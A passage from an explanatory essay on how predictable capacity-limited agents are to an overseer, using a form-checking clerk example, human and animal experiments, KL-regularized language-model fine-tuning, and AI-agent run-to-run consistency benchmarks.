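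### What the capacity limit restricts

An overseer who knows only the overall frequencies of the actions has an average log loss of H(A). One who also sees the state and knows the policy has an average log loss of H(A|S). Since H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S), the difference between the two losses is I(S;A), which cannot exceed C.

The capacity limit therefore bounds how much an overseer can learn about the action by looking at the state. If the clerk's capacity is 0.2 bits, seeing each form can cut the supervisor's log loss by at most 0.2 bits per form, however expert the supervisor is. A supervisor who sees only a summary of the form cannot learn more than that, and usually learns less. The limit does not bound how random the action remains once the state is known, as the coin-tossing diner showed.

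For the clerk's best policy, the terms change with capacity as follows:

| Capacity, used in full (bits) | H(A) | H(A\|S) | Best guess without seeing the form | Best guess after seeing the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.114 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.398 | 0.098 | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.447 | 0.047 | 90.7% | 99.2% |
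| 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 90.0% | 100% |

As a clerk's capacity grows, the remaining uncertainty about a single decision rises from zero to a peak of about 0.127 bits, when capacity is near 0.17 bits, and then falls back to zero. More capacity therefore makes single decisions harder to predict if the clerk has almost none, but easier if the clerk already has 0.3 bits.

The pattern depends on the task. If half the forms were faulty, the clerk would return half of them at every capacity above zero. H(A) would then stay at 1 bit and H(A|S) would be 1 − C, so every increase in capacity would make the clerk more predictable. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) describes animals with low policy complexity as more random in their choices. This description fits a task with evenly balanced states better than the clerk's task, where the clerk with the least capacity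 is perfectly predictable.

At 0.1 bits, seeing the form doesn't improve the best guess, because "pass" is the more likely action for both kinds of form. The log loss still falls from 0.214 to 0.114 bits, because the supervisor has learned that a return is much more likely than usual, though still less likely than a pass. An overseer could use that to double-check risky cases, but best-guess accuracy would not reflect it.

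Averaging over states obscures even more. At 0.2 bits, the supervisor's 95.4% accuracy combines 99.7% on good forms with only 57% on faulty ones, which account for almost four fifths of H(A|S). The average is nearly irrelevant if the supervisor is worried about the faulty forms.

### Totals over many decisions

If the clerk's decisions are independent of one another, the number of returns in n forms has an average of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), where p is the overall chance of a return. The average grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only with its square root. At 0.2 bits, p is 5.95%:

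| Forms | Expected returns | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 5,950 | 75 | 1.3% |

As the number of forms grows, the total becomes more predictable in relative terms, but the next decision is as uncertain after 100,000 forms as it was at the start.

The exact sequence of decisions becomes harder to predict as it gets longer. Savas and colleagues calculate the entropy of a whole path by multiplying the uncertainty in each state by the expected number of visits to it, then adding the results. The same calculation works for the clerk. In a batch of 900 good forms and 100 faulty ones, each good form contributes 0.03 bits and each faulty form 0.99 bits, for a total of about 125 bits. A supervisor who saw all 1,000 forms and made the best guess about each decision would have less than one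 chance in 10²⁵ of getting every one right.

Seeing the forms makes the total somewhat easier to forecast. For this batch, the standard deviation falls from 7.5 returns to 5.2 because the supervisor no longer has to allow for chance variation in the number of faulty forms, and the remaining variation comes from the clerk.

All of this assumes that the decisions are independent, which an overseer should not take for granted. A clerk who has a bad morning may make many similar mistakes, and several copies of one program may share a source of noise. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of returns rises from 7.5 to about 25 for 1,000 forms, and from 75 to about 2,400 for 100,000 forms. Beyond a certain point, adding forms no longer helps, and the observed frequency of returns keeps a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points around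 its average of 6%.

### What the overseer has to know

To calculate the policy from the softmax formula, an overseer needs the agent's values Q(s,a), the frequency of each state, and either the inverse temperature β or the capacity limit. The Blahut-Arimoto iteration computes the remaining terms. Only the product βQ enters the formula, so measuring Q in the wrong units doesn't change the policy if β is rescaled to compensate.

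Being wrong about the relative values is more serious. Say the supervisor assumes that the clerk cares equally about both kinds of mistake, when in fact the clerk gains 2 from returning a faulty form and 1 from passing a good one. At 0.2 bits, the best policy then changes as follows:

| | Supervisor's forecast | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty forms returned | 57% | 67% |
| Good forms returned | 0.3% | 1.9% |
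| All forms returned | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| H(A\|S) | 0.125 bits | 0.215 bits |

The clerk's capacity is the same in both columns, but the remaining uncertainty is about 70% higher in one than in the other. The supervisor also underestimates wrongly returned good forms by a factor of six, even though the error in Q concerned faulty forms. This mistake adds only 0.03 bits per form to the unavoidable log loss of 0.215 bits, so an overseer who judged the forecast by its average log loss could easily miss the mistake.

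An error in β most affects actions that are much worse for the agent. For a given P(a), changing β by 0.5 changes the odds between two actions by a factor of e^(0.5 × gap in value), which is about 1.6 for a gap of 1 and about 150 for a gap of 10.

The state frequencies can change even if no one modifies the agent. Suppose the share of faulty forms rises from 10% to 30%. A clerk limited to 0.2 bits per form can't keep using the old policy, which would now use 0.35 bits because the action would reveal more about which kind of form had arrived. The clerk therefore has to treat at least one kind of form differently than before.

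How the best policy changes depends on whether the clerk has a fixed cap on information or pays a fixed price for it:

| | Faulty forms returned | Good forms returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faulty | 57% | 0.3% |
| 30% faulty, same cap of 0.2 bits | 51% | 4.8% |
| 30% faulty, same price for information | 89% | 1.8% |

Under the cap, β falls from 3.03 to 1.51 and H(A|S) rises from 0.125 to 0.495 bits. The supervisor is about four times as uncertain about what the clerk will do, even though the clerk's capacity has not changed. An overseer who estimates β from behaviour, as Gershman and Lak did for their animals, should therefore not apply that estimate to a different mix of states.

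The overseer can avoid the formula by counting what the agent does in each state. This requires no knowledge of Q or β, and it also works for agents whose policies are not optimal. Such agents may be common, since Lai and Gershman found that most of their participants fell short of the best possible trade-off between reward and complexity. But counting takes time. To estimate the 57% figure with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, the supervisor needs about 100 faulty forms, which means watching the clerk handle about 1,000 forms. The counts also cover only the states that have already occurred, under the conditions in which they occurred.

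### Predicting the outcome without the moves

An overseer may care more about the outcome of an agent's actions than about the actions themselves. Forecasters treat predicting actions and predicting outcomes as separate problems. *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) describes two models trained on about 266,000 games between strong players. One gives the chances of a win, draw or loss from the current position, and the other ranks the legal moves by how likely a strong player is to choose them.

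In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used chess to show how much predicting frequencies can differ from predicting single actions. Yudkowsky is a weak player, but in any position he could give a probability to each move that the former world champion Garry Kasparov might make. If these forecasts are well calibrated and a computer draws its moves at random with exactly those probabilities, his forecast on every turn is the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he would expect to lose to Kasparov and to beat the computer easily.

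Arbital makes the same point by comparing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a randomised imitation of it. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you expect to do worse than before, because it has probably seen something you missed, but when the imitation makes the same move, you expect to win sooner, because it has probably drawn a bad move by chance.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the two clerks who each return 10% of forms. A supervisor who can't recognise faults gives every form a 10% chance of being returned, which is perfectly calibrated for the clerk who returns exactly the faulty ones. But a machine that drew its decisions from this forecast would behave like the other clerk, who returns forms at random. The supervisor spread the probability evenly because they couldn't tell which forms were faulty, so the machine would return some sound forms and accept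 some faulty ones.

So calibrated forecasts of actions are not enough to predict outcomes when the forecaster can't work through all the consequences of their own beliefs. Arbital attributes the different expectations about the result to this limit, since nobody has the computing power to follow the move probabilities through every possible game. Someone who knew Kasparov's true move probabilities in every position and had enough computing power could calculate the chance of a win. If his choices depended only on the position, a computer that drew from those true probabilities would play as well as he did. The thought experiment is therefore no evidence that a softmax policy plays badly, or that an overseer who knows the policy will misjudge its outcomes.

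There is also an argument that we can't predict the exact moves of a much better player, since anyone who could would play equally well by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that creative unpredictability is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". This limit comes from the observer's lack of skill, whereas H(A|S) remains even for an observer far more capable than the agent.

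We can predict Kasparov's win because we know what he is trying to do and that he is good at it. In a follow-up essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

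One reader objected that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without attributing intelligence to gravity. Another replied that the probabilities at each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball ends up, but for Kasparov we need to know his goal as well as the observer's move probabilities. A third compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but we can predict the temperature. The thermostat adjusts its actions to produce that temperature, so the temperature stays constant while the actions vary.

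We can also make this kind of prediction about a capacity-limited agent, with two qualifications. First, we can predict only the outcome that Q favours, which may not be the one the overseer wants. Second, the agent must be able to correct its mistakes. A driver who takes each turn correctly 95.4% of the time has only a 39% chance of getting 20 turns in a row right. If a wrong turn only adds a few minutes, the passenger will still reach the airport. But if a wrong turn at one junction leads onto a ferry, we have to predict that turn to predict the outcome.

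### Is the randomness real to the overseer?

The 0.125 bits of uncertainty at C = 0.2 apply to someone who sees the form and knows the policy. Someone who knows more may have none.

Any random policy can be rewritten as a fixed rule that takes the state and a random seed, A = g(S,Z), where the seed Z is independent of the state. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, give a simple recipe:

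1. For each action a, draw a random number z(a) from an exponential distribution with an average of 1.
2. When the state s arrives, calculate z(a)/π(a|s) for each action.
3. Take the action for which this is smallest.

Likely actions have large divisors, so they tend to win, and the exponential distribution makes each action win with probability exactly π(a|s).

For example, suppose the seed for one form is z(pass) = 1.2 and z(return) = 0.4. If the form is faulty, the clerk compares 1.2/0.432 = 2.8 with 0.4/0.568 = 0.7 and returns it. If the form is good, the clerk compares 1.2/0.997 = 1.2 with 0.4/0.003, which is well over 100, and passes it. Anyone who knows these two numbers can predict what the clerk will do in either case.

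Under this recipe, each seed makes the clerk follow one of three fixed rules for that form. With a probability of about 56.5% the rule is to sort correctly, with 43.2% it is to pass whatever arrives, and with 0.3% it is to return whatever arrives. The supervisor's remaining uncertainty depends on what the supervisor can see:

| What the supervisor knows besides the policy | Uncertainty per form |
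|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.325 bits |
| The seed | 0.265 bits |
| The form | 0.125 bits |
| The seed and the form | 0 |

The seed is worth little by itself, since the action usually depends on the form. Combined with the form, it gives complete action-level predictability.

Information theorists study this arrangement as channel simulation. One party sees the state and sends a message to another, who has to produce an action with the probabilities π(a|s). Both hold the same random seed. On average, the message can't be shorter than I(S;A) bits. Li and El Gamal proved that I(S;A) + log₂(I(S;A) + 1) + 5 bits are always enough for a single action. Li (2026) tightened the bound in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, which implies that I(S;A) + log₂(I(S;A) + 2) + 2 bits are enough. For a policy with a complexity of 100 bits, this lowers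 the guaranteed length from about 112 bits to about 109.

For a single form on the clerk's desk, these guarantees are too loose to be useful, but we can calculate the average message length directly. When the seed calls for sorting, the message must indicate whether the form is faulty. Otherwise it can be empty. It therefore averages 0.565 bits, nearly three times the policy complexity of 0.2 bits. An agent that handles each state separately may need to send noticeably more bits between its parts than its policy complexity.

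The overhead per action shrinks when the agent handles many states together. Li shows that, for a broad class of channels, the total overhead for n actions is at most ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For 1,000 actions, the logarithmic term is about 5 bits, or 0.005 bits per action.

With long batches, even the seed is unnecessary if only the average reward matters, as the example of the batch-reading clerk showed. Li and El Gamal recover Shannon's limit from their result for single actions and interpret a fixed seed as a kind of codebook that the sender and receiver agree on in advance. A supervisor who has the codebook and the whole batch can predict every decision.

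A supervisor cannot tell from a tally of actions whether a clerk is using a fixed codebook or fresh random numbers. *Coordination Capacity* (2009) shows that random codes are no better than deterministic ones at producing a desired set of long-run frequencies. Shared randomness becomes important under the stricter requirement that the whole sequence of actions have the right probability distribution. The supervisor could identify the clerk's method by presenting the same batch twice, since a clerk with a fixed codebook would make the same decisions both times, while one who drew fresh random numbers almost certainly would not.

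Whether an overseer can obtain the seed depends on the agent. A computer program usually gets its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence from the same seed, so an overseer can record the seed and run a copy. The copy must reproduce the rest of the computation exactly, and the overseer must receive the state early enough to run the copy before the agent acts. If the program uses physical noise instead, there is no seed to record in advance. For practical purposes, there is none for a person or an animal either. An overseer of such agents can predict only the probabilities of their actions.

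## Tests of the theory on people, animals and simulated learners

An overseer of a person or an animal can predict only the probabilities of its actions, so it matters whether the softmax formula gives the right ones. The most distinctive part of the formula is the factor P(a), which makes the agent more likely, in every state, to choose the actions it takes most often overall. Suppose two wrong actions are equally bad in some state. An agent with an ordinary softmax chooses them equally often, while a capacity-limited agent favours the one it takes more often in other states.

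### Mistakes lean towards common actions

Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 online participants. On each trial, a participant saw one of three images, pressed one of three keys within two seconds, and learned from a coloured border whether the answer was correct. Everyone did three tasks, each in two versions that differed in one respect.

The versions of the first task differed in how often each image appeared. When one image came up 60% of the time, its correct key became the most common one. In this version, when participants made mistakes on the other images, they pressed that key more often than the other wrong key, even though both earned the same reward. When all three images were equally common, participants showed no such preference.

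In the second task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. On those two images, participants preferred the shared key, although the other correct key was also rewarded every time.

The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and average reward fell, and choices became more random. Participants pressed the common key more often on the one image where it was only second best, but the corresponding mistake on the other two images did not become detectably more frequent.

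Lai and Gershman compared these results with two models that have no capacity limit: an ordinary softmax learner, and a learner that combines reinforcement learning with a separate working memory. Neither predicts a preference for the common key. Both also predict that people with more complex policies respond faster, but those people responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. However, several versions of the capacity-limited model fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports the factor P(a) but does not show how people set β.

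The preferences were modest, with standardised effects between 0.15 and 0.34. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, only about 56% to 63% of participants leaned towards the common key in each comparison. Knowing P(a) would help an overseer predict which mistakes a group will make, but it would be a poor guide to any one person's next mistake.

The model predicts how long a choice takes as well as how often each action is chosen. It assumes that an action takes longer when it is much more likely in the current state than it is overall. In principle, an observer who sees someone hesitate could therefore judge an uncommon action more likely, although Lai and Gershman did not test such forecasts.

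### Keys that people never press

Liu and Gershman gave 75 people a larger problem, with six images and seven keys. Each image had one correct key, which paid 1 point, and five wrong ones, which cost 0.18 points. The seventh key was safe and always paid 0.2. Participants had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond, depending on the block. With less time, they followed simpler policies, pressed the safe key more often and used fewer different keys.

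Liu and Gershman explain the last result by proposing that the agent first narrows the options to a few, called a consideration set, and then looks for the best policy among those. They model this by deleting the other actions and running the Blahut-Arimoto iteration on what remains. A deleted action has probability zero at every β, however valuable it is.

An action can therefore be missing for two different reasons. An optimal agent leaves an action unused when it isn't worth the information needed to use it well. An agent with a small consideration set may leave out an action that would be well worth using, because it never thought of it. An overseer who sees only that the action never occurs can't tell the two agents apart. The overseer can calculate from Q and β when the optimal agent would start using the action, but the other agent might start as soon as it has more time to think.

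Earlier research reviewed by Liu and Gershman suggests that people mostly think of actions that are good in many situations. In simulations with 16 states and 32 actions, Liu and Gershman found that this habit serves an agent well if its policy is simple and it considers few options. An agent with this habit is most likely to overlook actions that are excellent in one unusual state and poor everywhere else.

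The experiment counted the keys that people pressed, which may not be all the keys they considered. Each block had 96 trials, so a key that someone presses 1% of the time has a 38% chance of going unpressed in a block.

Thirteen participants used six or seven keys and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe one. Liu and Gershman suggest that they may have misremembered the payoffs. To predict their choices from the formula, an overseer would have to know the payoffs they remembered rather than the true ones.

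### Mice, dopamine and closeness to the optimum

Gershman and Lak reanalysed recordings of five mice over 55 sessions. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. In each block, correct answers on one side earned twice as much water as those on the other. The median session came within 3.1% of the best possible reward for its policy complexity.

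A softmax with P(a) also fitted the choices better than one without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because P(a) came from the same session's choices, and a mouse that favoured one side for any reason would produce a similar improvement.

The recordings also covered dopamine neurons. On the standard account, these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and the animal learns from that signal. If animals compress their policies through learning, the signal should also include a deduction for how far the chosen action departs from habit, log[π(a|s)/P(a)]. Gershman and Lak found that the dopamine response to reward was smaller after such actions, even after controlling for the amount of water and the action's usual value. If so, an animal could learn a compressed policy by trial and error, without computing anything like the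 softmax formula. However, the evidence is correlational, and the deduction was correlated with the size of the reward (r = 0.53), so separating their effects depends on the statistical model.

Earning close to the best possible reward is weak evidence that an agent's action probabilities match the formula. For example, the clerk's blend of correct sorting and automatic passing earns 0.953 per form, while the optimal policy with a capacity of 0.2 bits earns 0.954. A test based on average reward could hardly distinguish them, even though the clerk sometimes returns a good form under the optimal policy and never does under the blend.

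The theory also fits worst for the agents with the simplest policies. Gershman and Lai analysed a similar key-pressing task in which 49 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 36 healthy volunteers learned between two and six images at a time. The patients had simpler policies on average. Both groups earned less than the best possible reward for their policy complexity, and in both the shortfall was larger among people with simpler policies (the correlation between complexity and shortfall was about −0.6).

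### Simulated learners

Researchers can build a penalty for using information into a simulated learner and vary its size. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained simple learners to cross a grid without falling into a hole or off a cliff. (Sims is the cognitive scientist Chris Sims, not the economist who proposed rational inattention.) Their program subtracts a penalty proportional to log[π(a|s)/P(a)] from each reward, and estimates P(a) from a running average of its past actions.

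Each learner went through 20 versions of the grid, with 100 attempts at each. Under a weak penalty, learners specialised in the current version and lost a lot of reward when it changed. Under a stronger penalty they lost less, but the reward they reached by the end of each version also fell steadily as the penalty rose, so they had less to lose. Some heavily penalised learners did better just after a change than just before it. Wu and Sims attribute this to slow learning, since these learners were still improving when the grid changed.

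Wu and Sims trained 50 learners at each penalty, each with a different random seed to determine the chance events in training. They report that learners with simpler policies varied more from seed to seed, although in the caption to their cliff results they describe larger variance among more complex policies. If simpler policies do vary more, an information penalty could make it harder for an overseer to predict one trained learner by studying another, even when both had the same training tasks and penalty.

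### A fixed limit or a price

People may have a fixed cap on how much information they can process, or they may weigh the reward for processing more against the effort it takes. Raising the stakes can show which is true, because only an agent that weighs reward against effort becomes more careful.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people a screen of 100 red and blue balls and rewarded them for telling whether 49 or 51 were red. The task had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards the chance of winning $40. People became more accurate as the reward rose, which Dean and Neligh take as strong evidence against a fixed capacity.

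However, accuracy typically rose more slowly with the reward than it would if each bit of information carried a constant penalty. Under that assumption, the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with the reward, so someone who is right 60% of the time for 5 points should be right 96% of the time for 40 points and more than 99.9% of the time for 95. In the journal version, Dean and Neligh (2023) direct this objection at penalties that are linear in Shannon entropy. It doesn't rule out a penalty per bit that rises as a person uses more information.

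*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) reports four experiments, with 97 to 153 participants each, that tested for a penalty on policy complexity. People used more complex policies when they had more images to tell apart, when correct answers earned larger rewards, and when there was a longer pause between trials. The pause matters because complex policies take longer to carry out, and if the next trial starts immediately, slow choices sharply reduce the number of rewards a person can earn in a session.

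A person who always used all of a fixed capacity would not change policy complexity in these ways. Participants also used simpler policies than the ones that would have earned them the most, even after accounting for the time complex policies take. In all four experiments, a quadratic penalty on complexity, in which each additional bit adds more than the last, fitted better than a linear penalty or none.

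Liu and colleagues did not plan this modelling in advance, and to model the reward experiment they had to assume that people value correct answers in themselves. In the low-paid version, the best and worst possible performances differed in pay by less than a cent, so a purely financial model predicts that people would ignore the images, but they did not.

There is also some evidence of a stable limit. Lai and Gershman found that people's policy complexity was correlated across tasks, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. But they note that this could reflect either people's capacity or how much effort they chose to make. Liu and colleagues accept that a hard limit must exist, since a brain has finitely many neurons, but they think that people may stop short of it because the last bits take too many resources.

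The kind of limit makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose the clerk starts at 0.2 bits with an error rate of 4.6%, and all the rewards double:

| Limit on information | Error rate after rewards double |
|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 4.6% |
| Purely quadratic cost | 2.2% |
| Constant price | 0.2% |

A supervisor who had watched the clerk only at the original stakes could not tell which of the three to expect.

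### Where the formula itself fails

A rising cost of information is compatible with the softmax formula, since it only changes β. Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments is harder to reconcile with the formula. Participants judged whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range, for example 41 to 50 or 51 to 60. The formula gives the same action probabilities in any two states with the same payoffs, such as 51 and 60 red balls. But people made more mistakes near the boundary between the halves, where the screens were harder to tell apart. No cost function that depends only on mutual information can produce this difference. The best-fitting models assigned a higher cost to distinguishing similar states.

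Where the formula fails in this way, an overseer who knows which states look alike can tell which single choices are more likely to go wrong, even when the payoffs are identical. An overseer who relies on the formula would miss this and underestimate the error rate in the difficult cases.

Dean and Neligh also confirmed Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. In one problem, participants chose between a sure 50 points and an option worth slightly more in one state and less in the other. Another problem added a third option that paid 100 points in one state and nothing in the other, which made it worth looking closely at the screen. Models in which people always perceive the screen with the same amount of noise cannot explain why an existing option became more popular.

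### Noise, faulty inference or unseen history

In all these experiments, "randomness" means whatever variation remains once the experimenter has taken the state into account. It could have several sources, which differ in what would help an observer predict a single choice:

| Source of the variation | If the same case comes up again | What would help to predict the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the final selection | The choice may change | Nothing before the selection itself |
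| Noise while weighing the evidence | The choice may change | Access to the agent's conclusion before it acts |
| Systematic mistakes in weighing the evidence | The choice is the same | A better model of those mistakes |
| Unrecorded history | The choice is the same if the history is too | A record of earlier events |

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task designed to separate these sources. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns in quick succession, then judged which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. The unexplained variability grew almost in proportion to the number of patterns, whereas it would not have depended on that number if chance entered only at the final selection.

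Poor eyesight could not explain the result either. When participants had to judge only the last pattern, they could distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees. Blurred vision alone would account for their mistakes over whole sequences only if that threshold were about 21 degrees. In a model with all three sources of noise, the weighing of evidence accounted for roughly nine tenths of the variability or more, and perception and the final selection together accounted for the rest.

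*Computational learning noise in human decision-making* (Findling, 2018) similarly argues that noise in choosing actions does not fully explain how much people's behavior varies in changing environments. Both findings fit the version of rational inattention in which the clerk gets a blurred impression of the form and then simply acts on it.

The review *Noise in Cognition* points out that apparent noise in weighing evidence could also come from deterministic but incorrect calculations. Drugowitsch and colleagues checked this by showing participants each sequence twice, at different times, without telling them. Deterministic errors would produce the same answer both times, while noise would often produce different ones. About a third of the departure from ideal choices was systematic. The researchers conclude that the other two thirds limit how predictable human choices can ever be. This limit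 applies to an observer who knows the evidence and the person's biases. An observer who could read the person's conclusion from brain activity before the key press might predict better.

History had only a small effect in that task, but it can matter more in others. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* studies people who predict the next item in a sequence. In its model, limited precision makes people keep a fading count of past patterns. If the count keeps 80% of its weight at each step, an event ten steps back matters about a tenth as much as the latest one. An observer who ignores the sequence would see unexplained variation in the predictions, and a simple record of recent events would explain some of it.

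Learning can also make predictable choices look random in the key-pressing tasks. Suppose a participant presses a wrong key the first 10 times an image appears and the right key the next 20 times. Over the whole block, the choices for that image have an entropy of 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss, but someone who followed the learning could predict nearly every press.

### One-in-a-million actions

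Laboratory tasks provide little evidence about very rare actions, partly because they are too short. Lai and Gershman's participants completed about 120,000 trials between them. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each trial would have an 89% chance of never appearing in the experiment.

Accidental key presses are a second difficulty. If the formula gives a key a probability of one in a million, but a participant hits it by accident once in a thousand presses, the data would show the rate of accidents and would not test the formula's prediction.

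Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from common mistakes to rare ones, and the result depends on the shape of the information cost. Under the Shannon cost, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the losses they cause grow. Dean and Neligh's participants improved more slowly than that when the reward for being right went up. If the same pattern holds for much larger stakes, people will make mistakes with very large losses more often than a softmax fitted to their everyday choices predicts.

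## How regular AI agents are from run to run

A researcher can give an AI agent the same task many times without the agent remembering earlier attempts. This makes it easier to test on AI agents than on people whether an observer can predict single actions or only how often each occurs. Most current agents run on language models, which also choose using a softmax, but their softmax does not come from a capacity limit, so the theory applies to them only partly.

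### How far the theory applies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. A token that scores 2 points above another is 7.4 times as likely at T = 1 and 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

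This has the same form as a softmax policy with β = 1/T, but the scores are not the values Q(s,a). A model's initial training teaches it to predict the next token of existing text, so a high score means only that the token is likely in such text. The operator can also set T freely, whereas a capacity-limited agent's task and capacity determine its β.

Fine-tuning brings language models closer to the theory. Developers continue the training with a reward r(x,y) for giving answer y to prompt x. To keep the model from drifting too far, they often subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original, π_ref. For each prompt, the aim is then to maximise

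Σ π(y|x)r(x,y) − λ·D(π‖π_ref)

where λ is the penalty per nat. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = λ ln(π*/π_ref) + λ ln Z. If we substitute this for r in the objective, π_ref cancels out and what remains is

λ ln Z(x) − λ·D(π‖π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Machine-learning papers usually call the penalty β and write π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), so their β is the temperature.

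For example, suppose the original model answers 10% of complaints rudely, and a polite answer gets 1 more unit of reward than a rude one. With λ = 0.5, the odds of a polite answer rise from 9:1 to about 67:1, and 1.5% of answers are still rude. With λ = 0.1, about five in a million are still rude.

The formula is the one for a capacity-limited agent, with a fixed reference, π_ref, in place of P(a). The substitution matters because P(a) changes along with the policy, which can shrink an action's probability to exactly zero. With π_ref fixed, every output it allows keeps some probability, so rude answers become rarer as λ falls but never disappear.

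The reference also depends on the prompt. Suppose half of all prompts ask for the capital of France and half for the capital of Italy, and the original model always answers correctly. Its policy has a complexity of 1 bit, yet a fine-tuned model that behaves identically has a KL penalty of zero. The penalty therefore limits how far fine-tuning can change the model, but not how much of the prompt the model can take into account.

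Developers choose the penalty and can raise it, lower it or leave it out, so it doesn't reflect a limit on what the model can do either. A language model must have finite capacity, but its operator can make it more or less random without changing that capacity. An overseer therefore can't use the theory to predict how regular such an agent will be, and someone has to measure it.

### Similar actions in a different order

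In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service, talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of the τ-bench tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times.

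The twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, the agent's ability to judge its own success, and safety. Two of the consistency metrics roughly match the distinction between predicting how often an agent takes each action and predicting which action it takes in a single run.

The frequency score compares how often each type of action, such as a web search, occurs in two runs of the same task. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

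½D(p‖m) + ½D(q‖m)

where p and q are the action frequencies in the two runs and m is their average. Unlike the KL divergence, this measure is symmetric and never infinite.

The order score compares the two sequences of actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.

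Suppose an agent's steps are search, read, search, read, answer in one run and search, search, read, read, answer in the next. Each kind of step occurs equally often in both runs, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the five steps, so the order score is 0.6.

The results come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and from the page Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

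| | Frequency score | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 agents, both benchmarks | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Range, both benchmarks | 0.77–0.90 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Range, GAIA only | 0.71–0.90 | 0.53–0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All 15 agents score higher on frequency than on order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". GPT-5.5 has the lowest scores of any agent on GAIA but is quite regular on τ-bench, where the tools and rules leave it fewer ways to proceed. Measuring its regularity on one kind of task would therefore give an overseer a poor estimate of its regularity on the other.

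I would not read too much into the gap between the two scores, though.

Any difference in counts also changes the sequence, so under the paper's definitions the order score can never be higher than the frequency score. Princeton University's *Methodology* page gives a different version, which takes the square root of the divergence and compares only successful runs. Under that version, the order score can be higher. For example, if one run has ten searches and the other has nine searches and a file deletion, the frequency score is 0.77 and the order score is 0.90. In both versions the two scores have different scales, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.70 does not measure how much harder the order is to predict.

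The order score is also computed without testing anyone's predictions. A low score means that a schedule of the agent's actions drawn up in advance will often be wrong, but someone following the run may predict the agent better. For example, two runs may diverge because a web search returned different pages, and an observer who saw those pages might have predicted the agent's next step.

Softmax draws cannot explain all of this variation, because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is picked, and everything after that token may differ. The reasoning models had no temperature setting, however, and ran on their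 providers' defaults, so softmax draws may account for some of their variation.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. This fits the intuition that a simpler agent is easier to predict, although model size is not the same as policy complexity.

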